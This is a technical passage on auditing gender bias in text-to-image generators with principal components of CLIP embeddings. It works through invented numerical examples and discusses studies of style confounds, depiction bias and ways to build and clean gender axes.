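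A rough calculation shows that style could contribute more variance than gender even when most of the pictures share one style. If a fraction q of the pictures belongs to one group, the rest belong to another, and the group averages are a distance s apart, the difference between the groups contributes q(1 − q)s² to the variance. In a set with equal numbers of women and men whose averages are a distance g apart, gender contributes 0.25g². Now suppose that one picture in ten is a painting, equally often of a woman or a man, that the rest are photographs, and that the averages for paintings and photographs are 2g apart. Style then contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × (2g)² = 0.36g².

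Experiments by Haas and colleagues suggest that photographic style alone is not enough to make the components interpretable. They repeated the analysis with models trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms and found the components harder to interpret, which they attribute to the less structured data. Churches differ in viewpoint, distance and surroundings, whereas in CelebA the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place. Alignment and a single kind of subject probably matter as well as style. A researcher could test the effect of style by replacing some photographs in a set of aligned faces with painted versions of the same faces and recomputing the components. Shifting and rescaling some of the faces instead would test the effect of alignment.

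Images generated from a text prompt are less uniform. The word "portrait" can produce an oil painting or a photograph, and "a photo of a doctor" can produce a close-up, a full figure or a scene on a hospital ward. An auditor who wants the components to describe people should at least ask for photographs and crop every picture to the face. However, cropping removes the white coat and the stethoscope, which may be part of how the generator's images of male and female doctors differ.

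### Human and AI-made paintings

The leading components sometimes separate images by how they were made. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) embedded human-made and AI-generated paintings and ran PCA on the combined set. The two kinds formed largely separate groups along the first two components, although the PCA used no labels for origin.

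Asperti used three collections. AI-WikiArt has 39,530 paintings by 128 artists, along with pictures from three generators. AI-Pastiche has 1,474 imitations of Western painting, made by 19 generators from 73 prompts. The third is the European paintings at the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The separation appeared both in AI-WikiArt and in AI-Pastiche combined with the National Gallery paintings. Asperti reports that using other versions of CLIP made no significant difference. He stresses that these components are specific to his data and don't describe CLIP space in general.

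He then tried to find out which visual differences were responsible. The table shows the simplest tests. The crop results come from a classifier trained on complete CLIP embeddings. The other results describe either the embeddings or the pictures' positions along the original components.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Save each image again as a PNG file | Embeddings unchanged |
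| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Groups slightly closer, still mostly separate |
| Fine detail | Shrink to 112 × 112 pixels, then enlarge | Groups still largely separate |
| Medium and fine detail | Shrink to 24 × 24 pixels, then enlarge | Groups overlap substantially |
| Texture in a tiny area | Use crops 10% as wide as the picture's shorter side | 51.6% accuracy, about chance |
| Patterns over a larger area | Use crops 40% as wide | 94.3% accuracy |

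The PNG test is weaker than Asperti suggests. PNG files keep every pixel, so saving a picture as a PNG cannot remove traces left by earlier JPEG compression. The shrinking test is better evidence that such traces do not explain the separation between the groups, because shrinking the pictures to 112 × 112 pixels destroys most of the fine detail but leaves the groups largely separate.

Measures of brightness and contrast were only weakly related to the components. A linear model using the directions of edges in small patches across the picture accounted for 30% of the variance in scores on the first component, and a small neural network using the same information accounted for 39%. Shuffling the patches across the whole picture reduced the network's figure to 4%, so its predictions depended on how the patches were arranged.

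The best description was the scattering transform, which measures how strongly a picture responds to filters of different sizes and orientations, and how those responses combine across sizes. The AI-made paintings had stronger responses at every size that Asperti examined. The transform accounted for 41% of the variance with a linear model and 60% with a neural network. The subjects of the paintings may account for part of the remaining 40%, since 73 modern prompts are unlikely to cover the same mixture of scenes as a museum collection.

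Asperti also altered individual pictures to move them along the first component. A program repeatedly adjusted the pixels of an AI-made painting to raise its score v₁ · (f(x) − μ), where f(x) is the picture's CLIP embedding. The program limited the change to each pixel and penalised isolated specks of noise. In the four examples for which Asperti gives figures, no pixel changed by more than 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 12 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The pictures looked almost the same, but their scores rose by 0.21 to 0.40, compared with a range of 0.48 among their starting scores.

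These four are strong cases. In a separate comparison across all of AI-Pastiche, pictures moved by 0.079 on average. The experiment shows that two pictures can look alike and still have very different scores on a leading component, so a viewer who compares them cannot be sure of finding the feature that the component responds to. It doesn't show that the original separation rests on features too faint to see, because the test used changes designed to move the score. Researchers have long known that neural networks are sensitive to such changes, and a generator is unlikely to produce them by chance.

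This evidence is indirect for portraits, because Asperti studied only paintings and leaves open whether photographs behave the same way. All 200 doctor images are also generated, so a component separating human-made from AI-made pictures could not appear among them. Such a component could appear if the auditor added real photographs of doctors and ran PCA on the combined set. If the real photographs also showed a larger share of women, gender and origin would vary together, and the first component could reflect both. Computing components for each source separately and then comparing them is safer.

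### SliderSpace and the range of pictures of people

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, turned principal components into controls for a generator. For one prompt, they generate about 5,000 samples from different starting noise. They embed each sample with CLIP, using an estimate of the finished picture at each denoising step, and compute the principal components. Then they train one adapter, a small set of extra weights for the generator, for each component. For component vᵢ, training minimises

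1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ),

where Δφᵢ is the change in the picture's CLIP embedding when the adapter is switched on. The user can then turn each adapter up or down like a slider. The researchers' main experiments used a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, for which they could find and train 64 sliders in under two hours on one graphics processor.

The method was designed for artists, and some of its steps would be unsuitable for an audit. When the fast model produces pictures that are too similar, Gandikota and colleagues sample from the original, slower model or have a language model write more varied prompts. This gives more useful sliders, but the components then describe the enlarged set. An auditor who did this for "a photo of a doctor" would partly measure which doctors were described in the language model's prompts.

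The researchers also compared how much pictures vary for different prompts. The 50th component for "person" had about as much variance as the 20th for "waterfalls". They attribute this to people being more common in the training data. A simpler explanation is that people look more varied than waterfalls do, and comparing a few subjects can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the variation in pictures of people extends well beyond the first few components. Gender could be far down the list or spread over several components, so an auditor who inspects only the top three may not find it.

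The embedding model also affects which directions are found. When Gandikota and colleagues looked for directions in the generator's own output instead of CLIP space, their sliders mainly controlled colour, texture and shape. When they used FaceNet, a face-recognition model, the sliders for "person" controlled attributes such as appearance and age. A report on principal components should therefore name the embedding model as well as the prompt, the generator and the number of images.

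### What a name leaves uncertain

PCA produces a list of numbers for each component, and a person or program has to name the component. Femiani and colleagues' program chose its words based on the 100 highest-scoring images out of 70,000. "Women" may describe those 100 images well but not how the other 69,900 are ordered. An auditor also can't tell from that name what is at the other end of the component, which could be men or something more specific, such as men with beards.

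A direction can also get a plausible name without being a principal component. Femiani and colleagues added random directions to their candidates, and the naming program produced "beard" and "glasses" for one of them. In a space of face embeddings, the faces at opposite ends of most directions probably differ visibly in some way. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that a component captures one attribute or that the attribute is important in the set.

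Using CLIP to name directions in CLIP space adds its own errors. For some photographs of men, "a picture of a machinelearning" matched better than "a picture of a male". Names and professions still ranked highly when the template was "a man with {} hair". Some labels were slurs or stereotypes, and the researchers removed these by hand. Removing them is reasonable for an editing tool, but an auditor should record them, since they may reveal associations the audit is meant to find.

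Human viewers' descriptions gave some support to the labels on the cleaned-up directions. Femiani and colleagues made 342 pairs of pictures, each showing a face before and after one of six edits, and asked three online workers per pair for words describing the difference. For the edit labelled "female, women", 63% of the words were "gender", "female" or "woman", 14% were "hair" and 5% were "mouth". The researchers had already separated and filtered the directions used for the edits, so the results give little evidence of how people would name the original components.

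To label the sliders, Gandikota and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images, pairs of pictures with and without a slider applied and asked what had changed. They acknowledge that its labels are not always accurate. For the prompt "scientist", it labelled one slider "Black Lab Technician", but they point out that the pictures don't show whether the person is a technician or a scientist. The label also combines race with a job of lower status than the one in the prompt, and an auditor can't tell from the pictures alone whether that association came from the image generator or from Claude.

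An auditor can reduce these uncertainties by having people record the perceived gender, style and framing of every portrait before anyone sees the components, then comparing the component scores with those records across the whole set. If viewers name the components by eye, the auditor can mix in images from the ends of several random directions as a control, without telling viewers which are which. If viewers name the random directions as readily and agree on them as often, their names for the components should be treated as weak evidence.

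## Why principal components can miss gender bias

The 200 doctors could be almost entirely male even if PCA finds no gender component among them. A principal component points in the direction in which the portraits differ most, whereas a gender axis is the difference between the average for women and the average for men. If the set is biased, in that it has too many men, its average shifts towards the male end of the gender axis. PCA subtracts this average before computing any components, so the components don't reflect the shift.

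### How a group difference enters the variance

Let p be the share of women in the set, and let d = μ_f − μ_m be the difference between the average embeddings of the women and the men. The covariance matrix then splits into two parts:

C = W + p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

W is the average covariance within the two groups, weighted by their sizes. It contains everything that varies among portraits of the same gender, such as style, lighting, pose and age. The second part adds a variance of p(1 − p)‖d‖² along d, and only this part contains the difference between women and men.

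*Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) uses this formula to show when PCA finds the difference between two groups. The first component lines up with d when the largest variance within each group is negligible compared with ‖d‖², the squared distance between the group averages. A set of portraits rarely meets that condition if it includes both paintings and photographs.

The leading principal components can miss a difference between groups. Chang (1983) proved in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* that components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily contain more of the distance between two groups. In one of his generated datasets, the distance was concentrated in the components with the largest and the smallest eigenvalues, so keeping only the leading components would have discarded part of it.

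Studies of art have found group differences in both the top components and later ones. In Asperti's collections, the first two components largely separated human-made from AI-made paintings. *AI Art Neural Constellation* (2024) also used CLIP embeddings, but concluded that the top components held what human and AI-made art had in common and that later ones held the differences. In that collection, the first 17 components accounted for half of the variance and the first 256 for 95%. The two results are compatible because which components hold a group difference depends on what else varies in the collection. Asperti notes that his two groups lie fairly close together in CLIP space, so even a modest difference can come first if nothing else in the set varies more.

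### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, two coordinates describe each of 200 portraits. The first, realism, is +3 for a painting and −3 for a photograph. The second, gender, is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Each coordinate also has random noise with a variance of 0.25. A pure gender axis is therefore (0, 1).

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 10 / 190 |
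| Paintings among the women | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Paintings among the men | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| First component | (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.18) | (1, 0) |
| Its share of the variance | 88% | 91% | 95% |
| Share of the variance along (0, 1) | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| Average gender coordinate | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

In case A, style and gender are independent. Realism has a variance of 9 + 0.25 = 9.25, and gender has 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The first component is realism, with 9.25/10.5 = 88% of the total variance, and the second is gender, with 12%. An auditor who looks at the two ends of the first component finds paintings at one and photographs at the other.

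With these numbers, even six paintings among the 200 portraits would give realism more variance than gender.

In case B, the generator paints most of the women and photographs most of the men. Realism and gender now have a covariance of 1.5, and the first component tilts slightly towards gender, to (0.98, 0.18). It still sorts the portraits mainly by style. But 75 of the 100 highest-scoring portraits show women and 75 of the 100 lowest-scoring ones show men, so an auditor could easily label the component "gender".

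An axis built from labels can fail in the same way. The women average (1.5, 1) and the men average (−1.5, −1), so the difference of means is (3, 2), which lies mostly along the realism direction. On this axis, before rescaling, a painted man scores 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7 and a photographed woman scores −7. Fisher's discriminant, which divides by the spread within each group, gives about (0.43, 8), which lies almost entirely along the gender direction. The next table compares the three directions in case B after scaling each to length one.

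| Direction | Unit vector | Cosine with the first component | Share of the variance | Portraits on the wrong side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | (0.98, 0.18) | 1.00 | 91% | 50 of 200 |
| Difference of means | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.92 | 78% | 50 of 200 |
| Fisher's discriminant | (0.05, 1.00) | 0.23 | 14% | about 4 of 200 |

Fisher's discriminant works well here because each gender includes both paintings and photographs. Within each group, realism has a variance of 7 and gender only 0.25, so the formula gives realism little weight. If every woman were a painting and every man a photograph, both variances would be 0.25. The difference of means would be (6, 2), and Fisher's discriminant would be (24, 8), which points in the same direction. It would then be impossible to calculate from those portraits alone which part of the difference was due to gender.

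PCA shows gender less clearly as the output becomes more lopsided. Case C has the strongest bias and the least gender variance. With 95% men, the average gender coordinate is −0.9, and the variance before noise falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Noise raises it to 0.44, less than 5% of the total variance. If all 200 doctors were men, the gender coordinate would vary only because of noise.

PCA also can't distinguish case C from its mirror image, a set with 95% women. Both sets have the same value of p(1 − p), and therefore the same covariance matrix and components. In both sets, the average score on every component is zero.

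Centring still leaves one trace of the imbalance. In case C, it moves the women to +1.9 and the men to −0.1, so the women are 19 times as far from zero, which matches the 19 to 1 ratio of men to women. An auditor who already knows that a component follows gender, and which end is female, can work out the split from these scores. Without that knowledge, the same pattern could come from a set of ten paintings and 190 photographs.

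### A comparison on generated portraits

*Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* has the closest published comparison of the two kinds of direction, but it covers only one portrait prompt, "a portrait of an elderly person". The first component was a mixture, while another direction, also found without labels, followed gender closely.

To find that second direction, the researchers made thousands of small random changes to each portrait's compressed form, using the generator to keep the result a plausible picture for the prompt. Pictures halfway between an elderly man and an elderly woman are presumably rare, so a portrait that starts as a man tends to stay one for a long time. Features with common intermediate values can change more freely. The researchers then computed a matrix much like a covariance matrix, but it compares each portrait's embedding with its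 embedding many steps later. Its leading eigenvector, called DA1, is the direction in which the portraits best preserve their differences over time. With no steps in between, the calculation is ordinary PCA.

Positions along DA1 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with gender (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.94). DA1 had a cosine of 0.56 with a gender axis and 0.514 with the first principal component, the latter an angle of 59°. One statistical test found more than one peak in the scores along DA1, as two groups would produce, but a second test did not. Scores along the first component showed no such grouping.

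This supports the derivation, but the evidence about the first component is weaker than that about DA1. Only a few portraits from each end support describing the component as a mixture of gender, realism and style. The two cosines also don't determine how close the component is to the gender axis, since they are compatible with any cosine between the component and the axis from −0.42 to almost 1.

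For the "crane" prompt, DA1 and the first component coincided. Birds and construction machines were about equally common and look very different, so both p(1 − p) and ‖d‖² were large, and the difference between the two groups was the largest source of variance.

DA1 has drawbacks as a replacement for PCA in an audit. It needs access to the generator's internals, and computing it for the elderly portraits took 24 hours on one graphics processor. When the researchers doubled the size of the random changes, DA1 moved towards the first principal component. The method also subtracts the average, so DA1 alone doesn't show how many of the portraits are men. For two well-separated groups, the paper's derivation implies that the strength of the direction is again proportional to p(1 − p), so it is also weaker when one gender is rare.

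Other methods that work without labels can also miss gender, for different reasons. Invariant coordinate selection looks for directions in which the scores have an unusual distribution, whatever their variance, so it can detect a small minority that adds little variance. But in simulations by *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace* (2024), the signal separating two groups disappeared when they made up 21% and 79% of the data. A set of doctors with 79% men would have this split, and the 76.4% that Gupta and Brown found across their 20 occupations is close to it. Like Fisher's discriminant, the method also has to invert a covariance matrix, so an auditor with only 200 portraits would have to reduce the number of coordinates first, and using PCA for this could discard gender.

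### When a component does follow gender

A component can follow gender when little else varies and both genders are common. If all the portraits in case A were photographs, realism would have only its noise variance of 0.25, and gender would become the first component, with 1.25/1.5 = 83% of the variance.

Collections of similar face photographs come closer to this condition. *GANSpace* (2020) ran PCA on the internal vectors of StyleGAN2, a generator trained on the FFHQ photographs. The first component controlled gender fairly cleanly, and the second mixed gender with head rotation. In CLIP embeddings of the FFHQ photographs themselves, Femiani and colleagues found gender on the second component, behind age. The order of the components therefore depends on the embedding space as well as the pictures.

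Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found something similar by clustering. They generated 2,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "A face of a person", then sorted the h-space activations into two clusters, which did not match gender. They then trained a small network to translate the activations into vectors close to the images' CLIP embeddings. In that space, gender formed clear clusters, but race and age still did not separate clearly. CLIP also supplied the gender labels, so comparing the clusters with the labels partly compares CLIP with itself. The prompt also specified only a face, so the setting could vary less than with "a photo of a doctor".

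An auditor can also create the balance deliberately by pooling 100 portraits from "a photo of a woman doctor" with 100 from "a photo of a man doctor". This raises p(1 − p) to its maximum of 0.25. Variation in style remains, so a perfectly balanced set can still have realism as its first component, as in case A.

Matched pairs reduce the variation further. *Strike a POSE* (2026) generates pictures of a man and a woman from the same random seed, so both start from the same noise. Subtracting each pair's average from its two members, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with words, removes whatever the two pictures share. *Strike a POSE* measures the differences that remain, including clothing, expression and framing.

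A component from a balanced set can then measure the shift among the neutral portraits, but only if the auditor subtracts the right average. The score should be

v · (x − μ_ref),

where v is the component, x is the embedding of a neutral portrait and μ_ref is the average of the balanced set. If the 190 men and 10 women of case C were all photographs, and the balanced set consisted of photographs too, their average score would be −0.9. Subtracting their own average instead would return it to zero. At this point, however, the method relies on gender labels in the prompts, and a difference of means computed from the same portraits is simpler.

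### Checking a component against a gender axis

The simplest way to measure how a gender axis relates to a set of principal components is to take the cosine between the axis a and each component vₖ. The sign of the cosine doesn't matter, because a component can point either way. The squared cosine is the share of the axis's squared length that lies along that component, so a cosine of 0.5 means a share of one quarter. With 200 portraits, at most 199 components have any variance, and part of the axis may lie outside all of them.

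In a space with 768 coordinates, two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.5 is much larger than chance would produce, but it still leaves three quarters of the axis unexplained. Even a high cosine doesn't guarantee that either direction measures gender. In case B, the first component and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.92 because both mostly followed realism. The auditor should repeat the check with an axis from a different source, such as phrases or style-matched portraits.

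The second check is the share of the variance that lies along the axis:

aᵀCa / Tr(C) = Σₖ λₖ(a · vₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ.

Measuring the variance along a gender axis can reveal gender information that is spread over many principal components, none of which looks like gender by itself. In a space with 768 coordinates, the average direction has 1/768, or 0.13%, of the variance. A gender axis with 2% would have about 15 times the average, even if no leading component aligned with it.

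Dehdashtian and colleagues published a related measure, the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS). They decompose the matrix of CLIP image embeddings into singular vectors uᵢ, which play the role of components, and singular values σᵢ, which measure their strength. With δ as the difference between the embeddings of two phrases, the score is

WALS = Σᵢ σᵢ(δ · uᵢ) / Σᵢ σᵢ.

The sign of each singular vector is arbitrary, so terms in this formula could cancel just because of how the signs were chosen. An auditor should use absolute values or squares instead. The embeddings also need to be centred first, because otherwise the first singular vector points largely towards the mean embedding.

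Dehdashtian and colleagues designed WALS to detect repetitive images, which can't be detected by counting how many show each gender. A generator could draw the same male doctor and the same female doctor over and over, and the count would look balanced. They therefore report WALS alongside a separate measure of how far an attribute's share exceeds its real-world share. An auditor needs both, because low variance along the gender axis could mean that the portraits are repetitive or, as in case C, that nearly all of them show one gender.

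The third check is whether the result holds under resampling. The auditor draws 200 portraits from the original 200 with replacement, recomputes the components and their cosines with the axis, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Components can change order between samples, so the auditor should match them by direction rather than rank. In case C, most samples would contain between 4 and 16 women, and the gender variance before noise would range from about 0.08 to 0.29. A component that depends on those few women may therefore be unstable.

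Two components with nearly equal variance can also rotate into each other from one sample to the next. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* reports an extreme case for DA1 in artificial data with four groups arranged in a circle. The two leading eigenvalues differed by only 3%, and DA1 turned by up to 89° between runs, although the plane containing the first two directions moved by at most 0.31°. PCA has the same weakness, so when two eigenvalues are close, the auditor should report how much of the gender axis lies in the plane the two components span and should not name them individually.

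## Separating gender from realism and style

A gender axis can place most women above most men and still measure other things, as in the invented example where the difference of means lay mostly along realism. To keep realism and style out of an axis, an auditor first has to know what else changes in the pictures when the gender changes. Several recent experiments examined this by changing only the gender word in a prompt.

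### What changes with the gender word

*Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025) compared sets of three prompts that differed only in their gender word, such as "person", "woman" and "man". Most of the prompts came from photo captions, and each set of three used the same seed. In three older versions of Stable Diffusion, the objects in the pictures differed significantly between women and men for every collection of captions. Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared equally often for both, so the differences came from objects the generator added. With one collection of captions and Stable Diffusion 2.0, 91% of the baseball teams that the researchers' software detected were in images from the prompts for men, and 78% of the salads were in images from the prompts for women.

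The pictures of a "person" were more similar to those of men than to those of women on every measure, including CLIP embeddings. A neutral portrait could therefore score towards the male end of an axis partly because of its clothes and setting.

Colour and composition also vary with gender, and how much they vary depends on the style. For *Gender Artifacts from Art History to Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Doh and colleagues (2026) built StyleGender, a dataset of about 74,000 images in 19 historical styles. It contains 18,631 artworks from the online collection WikiArt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev generated the rest. Together they produced 19,000 images from prompts that specified gender, style, framing and pose, and each model also generated a counterpart to every artwork from a caption.

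The researchers looked for gender artifacts, a term from a 2023 study by Meister and colleagues. A gender artifact is "a visual cue that is correlated with gender" that an image classifier can learn and a person can interpret. The researchers removed most of each picture and checked whether a classifier could still predict gender. The classifier gave each picture the majority label of the five pictures with the most similar CLIP embeddings. PixelSGA is its average accuracy on pictures shrunk to between 14 × 14 pixels and a single pixel. MaskSGA is its average accuracy with the people covered by rectangles, once with the background visible and once with it covered too. For both scores, 0.5 is chance.

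Among the historical artworks, Neoclassicism scored highest, with 0.70 on PixelSGA and 0.64 on MaskSGA, while Symbolism was close to chance at about 0.52. In the pictures generated from simple prompts, every style scored above chance. The average colour of a Rococo picture from Stable Diffusion alone predicted the gender with 74% accuracy. Artifacts were strongest in Rococo, Romanticism and Baroque for Stable Diffusion, and in Impressionism, Post-Impressionism and Contemporary Realism for FLUX.1.

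Images that Stable Diffusion generated from captions of the artworks had higher PixelSGA scores than the originals in most styles, and FLUX.1's images had consistently higher scores. Riccio and colleagues conclude that generators tend to amplify the artifacts in art history. The evidence is weaker for composition, since the historical works had higher MaskSGA scores in several styles, including Cubism and Surrealism. Part of the increase in PixelSGA may also arise because a classifier separates two groups more easily when each varies less, and images generated from short captions probably vary less than the work of many painters.

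An auditor therefore cannot separate gender from style just by putting the same style name in both prompts, because Rococo depictions of women and men still differ in colour.

### How generators pose women and men at work

In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied differences in how a generator shows women and men when the prompt specifies their gender, which they call depiction bias. They tested four generators on 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%). For each occupation, they generated pairs of pictures, using the same seed for both pictures in a pair. One prompt was "A realistic photograph of a woman working as" followed by the occupation, and the other replaced "woman" with "man".

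The researchers drew the features they compared from descriptions of the pictures instead of choosing them in advance. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, described each picture's activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and objects, with instructions to write "the person" and never to mention or infer gender. The researchers grouped the phrases into 533 to 599 concepts per generator and fixed these lists before comparing women with men. Gemini then answered yes or no for each concept in each picture, and other software estimated head position, held objects and age.

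To summarise the answers, Chakraborty and colleagues built a direction much like an image-defined axis. Let z(x) be the list of features for picture x, each rescaled to a comparable range. For occupation p,

u₋ₚ ∝ (mean z of women in all other occupations) − (mean z of men in all other occupations),

and the picture's score is u₋ₚ · z(x). A doctor with a high score looks the way the generator usually depicts women in the other 19 jobs. Leaving out the doctors prevents them from defining their own stereotype. The main version of the score covers activity, gaze, body, framing and objects. It leaves out hair length, facial hair and make-up, because a generator needs such cues to show the requested gender. Directions computed from two halves of the seeds had an average cosine of 0.87, so they were fairly stable.

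A second calculation separates the effect of the job from that of gender alone. For each concept, the researchers took the gap between women and men in an occupation and subtracted the gap when the prompt named no occupation:

role-specific gap = (women − men, as doctors) − (women − men, no occupation).

In images from all four generators, the women were less often performing a task or looking down at their work than the men, and more often idle or posing. The men more often held the tools of the job. PixArt-Σ, which had the largest gaps, favoured the man as the one doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations. The gap was larger in occupations with fewer women, significantly so in three of the generators. However, the ranking of occupations by gap size varied widely between generators, with rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.45.

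The gaps in activity and head position disappeared when the prompt named no occupation. For activity, this is weak evidence that the job causes the gap, because a plain portrait gives nobody a task to perform. The result for head position is more informative. By contrast, bare shoulders were about 60 percentage points more common among women in plain portraits, but this difference disappeared when the people pictured wore work clothes.

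Age was the most consistent difference. The women looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across generators. They also looked younger in plain portraits. In three generators, the age gap was wider in better-paid occupations.

Nobody checked the labels by hand. When a second language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labeled 800 of the pictures, the main gaps had the same direction but different sizes. The gap in performing a task was 19 percentage points with Claude's labels and 6 with Gemini's. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the gaps than for their size.

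### Early sampling steps and the averaging remedy

Chakraborty and colleagues also examined when the two pictures in a pair diverge. The difference in layout reached 80% of its final size after 11 to 12% of the sampling steps in three generators and after 25% in PixArt-Σ. To test whether later steps could undo this difference, they used the prompt for one gender in the early steps and then switched to the prompt for the other. The final picture kept 57 to 81% of the first prompt's layout. Pictures from the same three generators often kept the first gender too, and the second appeared in only 50 to 81% of them. In PixArt-Σ, where gender forms later, the second gender always appeared.

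Their remedy is to avoid committing to either gender early on. At each of the first K steps, the generator follows the average of its predictions for the two prompts,

v = ½ v(woman doctor) + ½ v(man doctor),

and after that it follows only the requested prompt. K covered between a fifth and two fifths of the steps. The table shows the results on new seeds. The first two columns of numbers give the average difference in score between the woman and the man in a pair, in standard deviations.

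| Generator | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction | Role-specific gap left | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 93% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 97% | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 79% | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 83% | 40% | 100% |

The 79 to 97% reduction in the score gap makes the remedy look more complete than it is, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the score. The role-specific gap, which adds up the sizes of the differences regardless of direction, fell by 58 to 72%. Fair Diffusion, an older method, reduced the score gap on Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.02 but increased the role-specific gap to 129% of its original size, because it reversed some of the stereotypes.

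The remedy also did less for features that form later. The combined difference in expression, clothing and grooming fell by only 13 to 28%, and the age gap by 29 to 40%. Jewellery worn only by the woman became more common in every generator, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Some of the improvement came from showing men at work less often. The share of women whose gender Claude could not tell rose from 13% with the original method to 21% with the remedy.

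### Balancing the reference pictures

The simplest control for an image-defined axis is to choose better reference pictures. With n same-seed pairs, such as "a photo of a woman doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor", the axis is

a ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢʷ − xᵢᵐ),

where xᵢʷ and xᵢᵐ are the embeddings of the woman and the man in pair i. This equals the difference of means for the same pictures, so pairing does not change the formula. Its benefit is precision, because differences in background or framing that come from the seed tend to cancel within each pair. Whatever the generator changes along with the gender word stays in the axis.

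If the women in the reference portraits pose and the men work, a male doctor who poses will score too far towards the female end. An auditor can avoid this by using reference portraits with no occupation, in which both sexes pose. But those portraits introduce bare shoulders, and the women and men in them still differ in age and smiling. The auditor could also use pairs made with the averaging remedy, which share more of their layout, but more of the women in them look ambiguous.

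Equal style mixes remove the differences that arise when one gender appears in paintings more often. The auditor can generate the same number of women and men in each of m styles, or compute a separate difference for each style and average them:

a ∝ (1/m) Σₖ (μ_f,k − μ_m,k),

where μ_f,k and μ_m,k are the mean embeddings of the women and men in style k. In the invented example, this gives (0, 2), which is pure gender, instead of (3, 2).

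Within a style, pictures of women and men can still differ in colour, as StyleGender's Rococo pictures do. If these differences are unrelated from style to style and similar in size, averaging over 19 styles shrinks them to about 1/√19, or 23%, of their size in a single style. Averaging does not shrink a difference common to all the styles, such as lighter colours for women.

### Regression on a realism score

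If the reference pictures already exist and their styles are unbalanced, the auditor can adjust for realism instead. People rate how photographic each picture looks, and the auditor fits

xᵢ = c + a gᵢ + b rᵢ + errorᵢ,

where gᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and rᵢ is the realism rating. The vector a is then the difference between women and men at the same level of realism, and the auditor uses it as the gender axis. This requires some women and men at similar levels of realism.

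The equation also assumes that gender changes the embedding in the same way in paintings and photographs. Adding a term for gᵢ × rᵢ relaxes that assumption. Noisy realism ratings remove only part of the confounding, which is harder to fix. The ratings should come from people or from software other than CLIP. If CLIP associates smooth skin with both women and paintings, its realism ratings will partly measure gender.

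One rating may not capture all of style. *StyleComposer* (Lee, Kang and Ahn, 2026) separated style into colour, texture and structure, and found that each was easiest to control through a different part of a diffusion transformer. Colour alone took up three coordinates in the generator's compressed images. CLIP may represent style differently, but an auditor could add separate ratings for colour and texture to the regression.

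### Projecting out a realism direction

Another control removes realism from an axis that already exists. The auditor computes a unit vector r from the difference between paintings and photographs, then subtracts the part of the gender axis that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a · r) r.

The new axis is at right angles to r, so moving a portrait's embedding along r no longer changes its score. Removing r from every portrait instead of from the axis gives identical scores.

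The formula removes everything along r, including any gender information there. This direction can contain gender information if, for example, the paintings used to compute r include more women than the photographs do. If a and r have a cosine of 0.6, the subtraction removes 0.6² = 36% of the squared length of a, and we can't determine from the formula how much of that was style.

Suppose that the first coordinate measures how painterly a portrait is and the second measures gender. Because of the extra women among the paintings, r comes out as (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Projecting it out of a perfectly clean gender axis gives

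(0, 1) − 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.48, 0.64).

Two portraits that differ by 1 in gender and in nothing else now differ by only 0.64 along the axis. A painterly look also now moves a portrait towards the male end, which it did not do before. Rescaling the axis to length one does not restore its original direction.

Balancing the paintings and photographs by gender prevents this error. But CLIP may still represent soft focus and femininity partly along the same direction. In that case, projection removes the shared part even if the auditor computed r correctly.

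*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* measured this kind of damage in an image classifier. The researchers added timestamps to some photographs and made white boxes more common in those photographs. Removing the timestamp direction made the classifier less accurate on clean photographs. When they instead fitted the directions jointly and penalized departures from right angles, the classifier did well on both clean and timestamped photographs. But too strong a penalty produced directions that no longer matched their concepts, so making the gender and realism directions perpendicular does not prove that an auditor has separated them correctly.

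Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, offer a projection that protects a second concept. Applied here, their matrix P would satisfy

P Σ_realism = 0 and P Σ_gender = Σ_gender,

where each Σ is the covariance between the embeddings and the concept's label. The first condition prevents any linear classifier from recovering realism, and the second leaves the covariance with gender unchanged. For an audit, the second condition has a drawback. With two gender labels, Σ_gender points along the difference of means, so any style that differs between the reference women and men is part of what the method preserves. The reference set still needs balancing first. The method also breaks down when the two covariances point in the same direction, as they do if all the women are paintings and all the men are photographs.

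### Testing the axis on held-out styles

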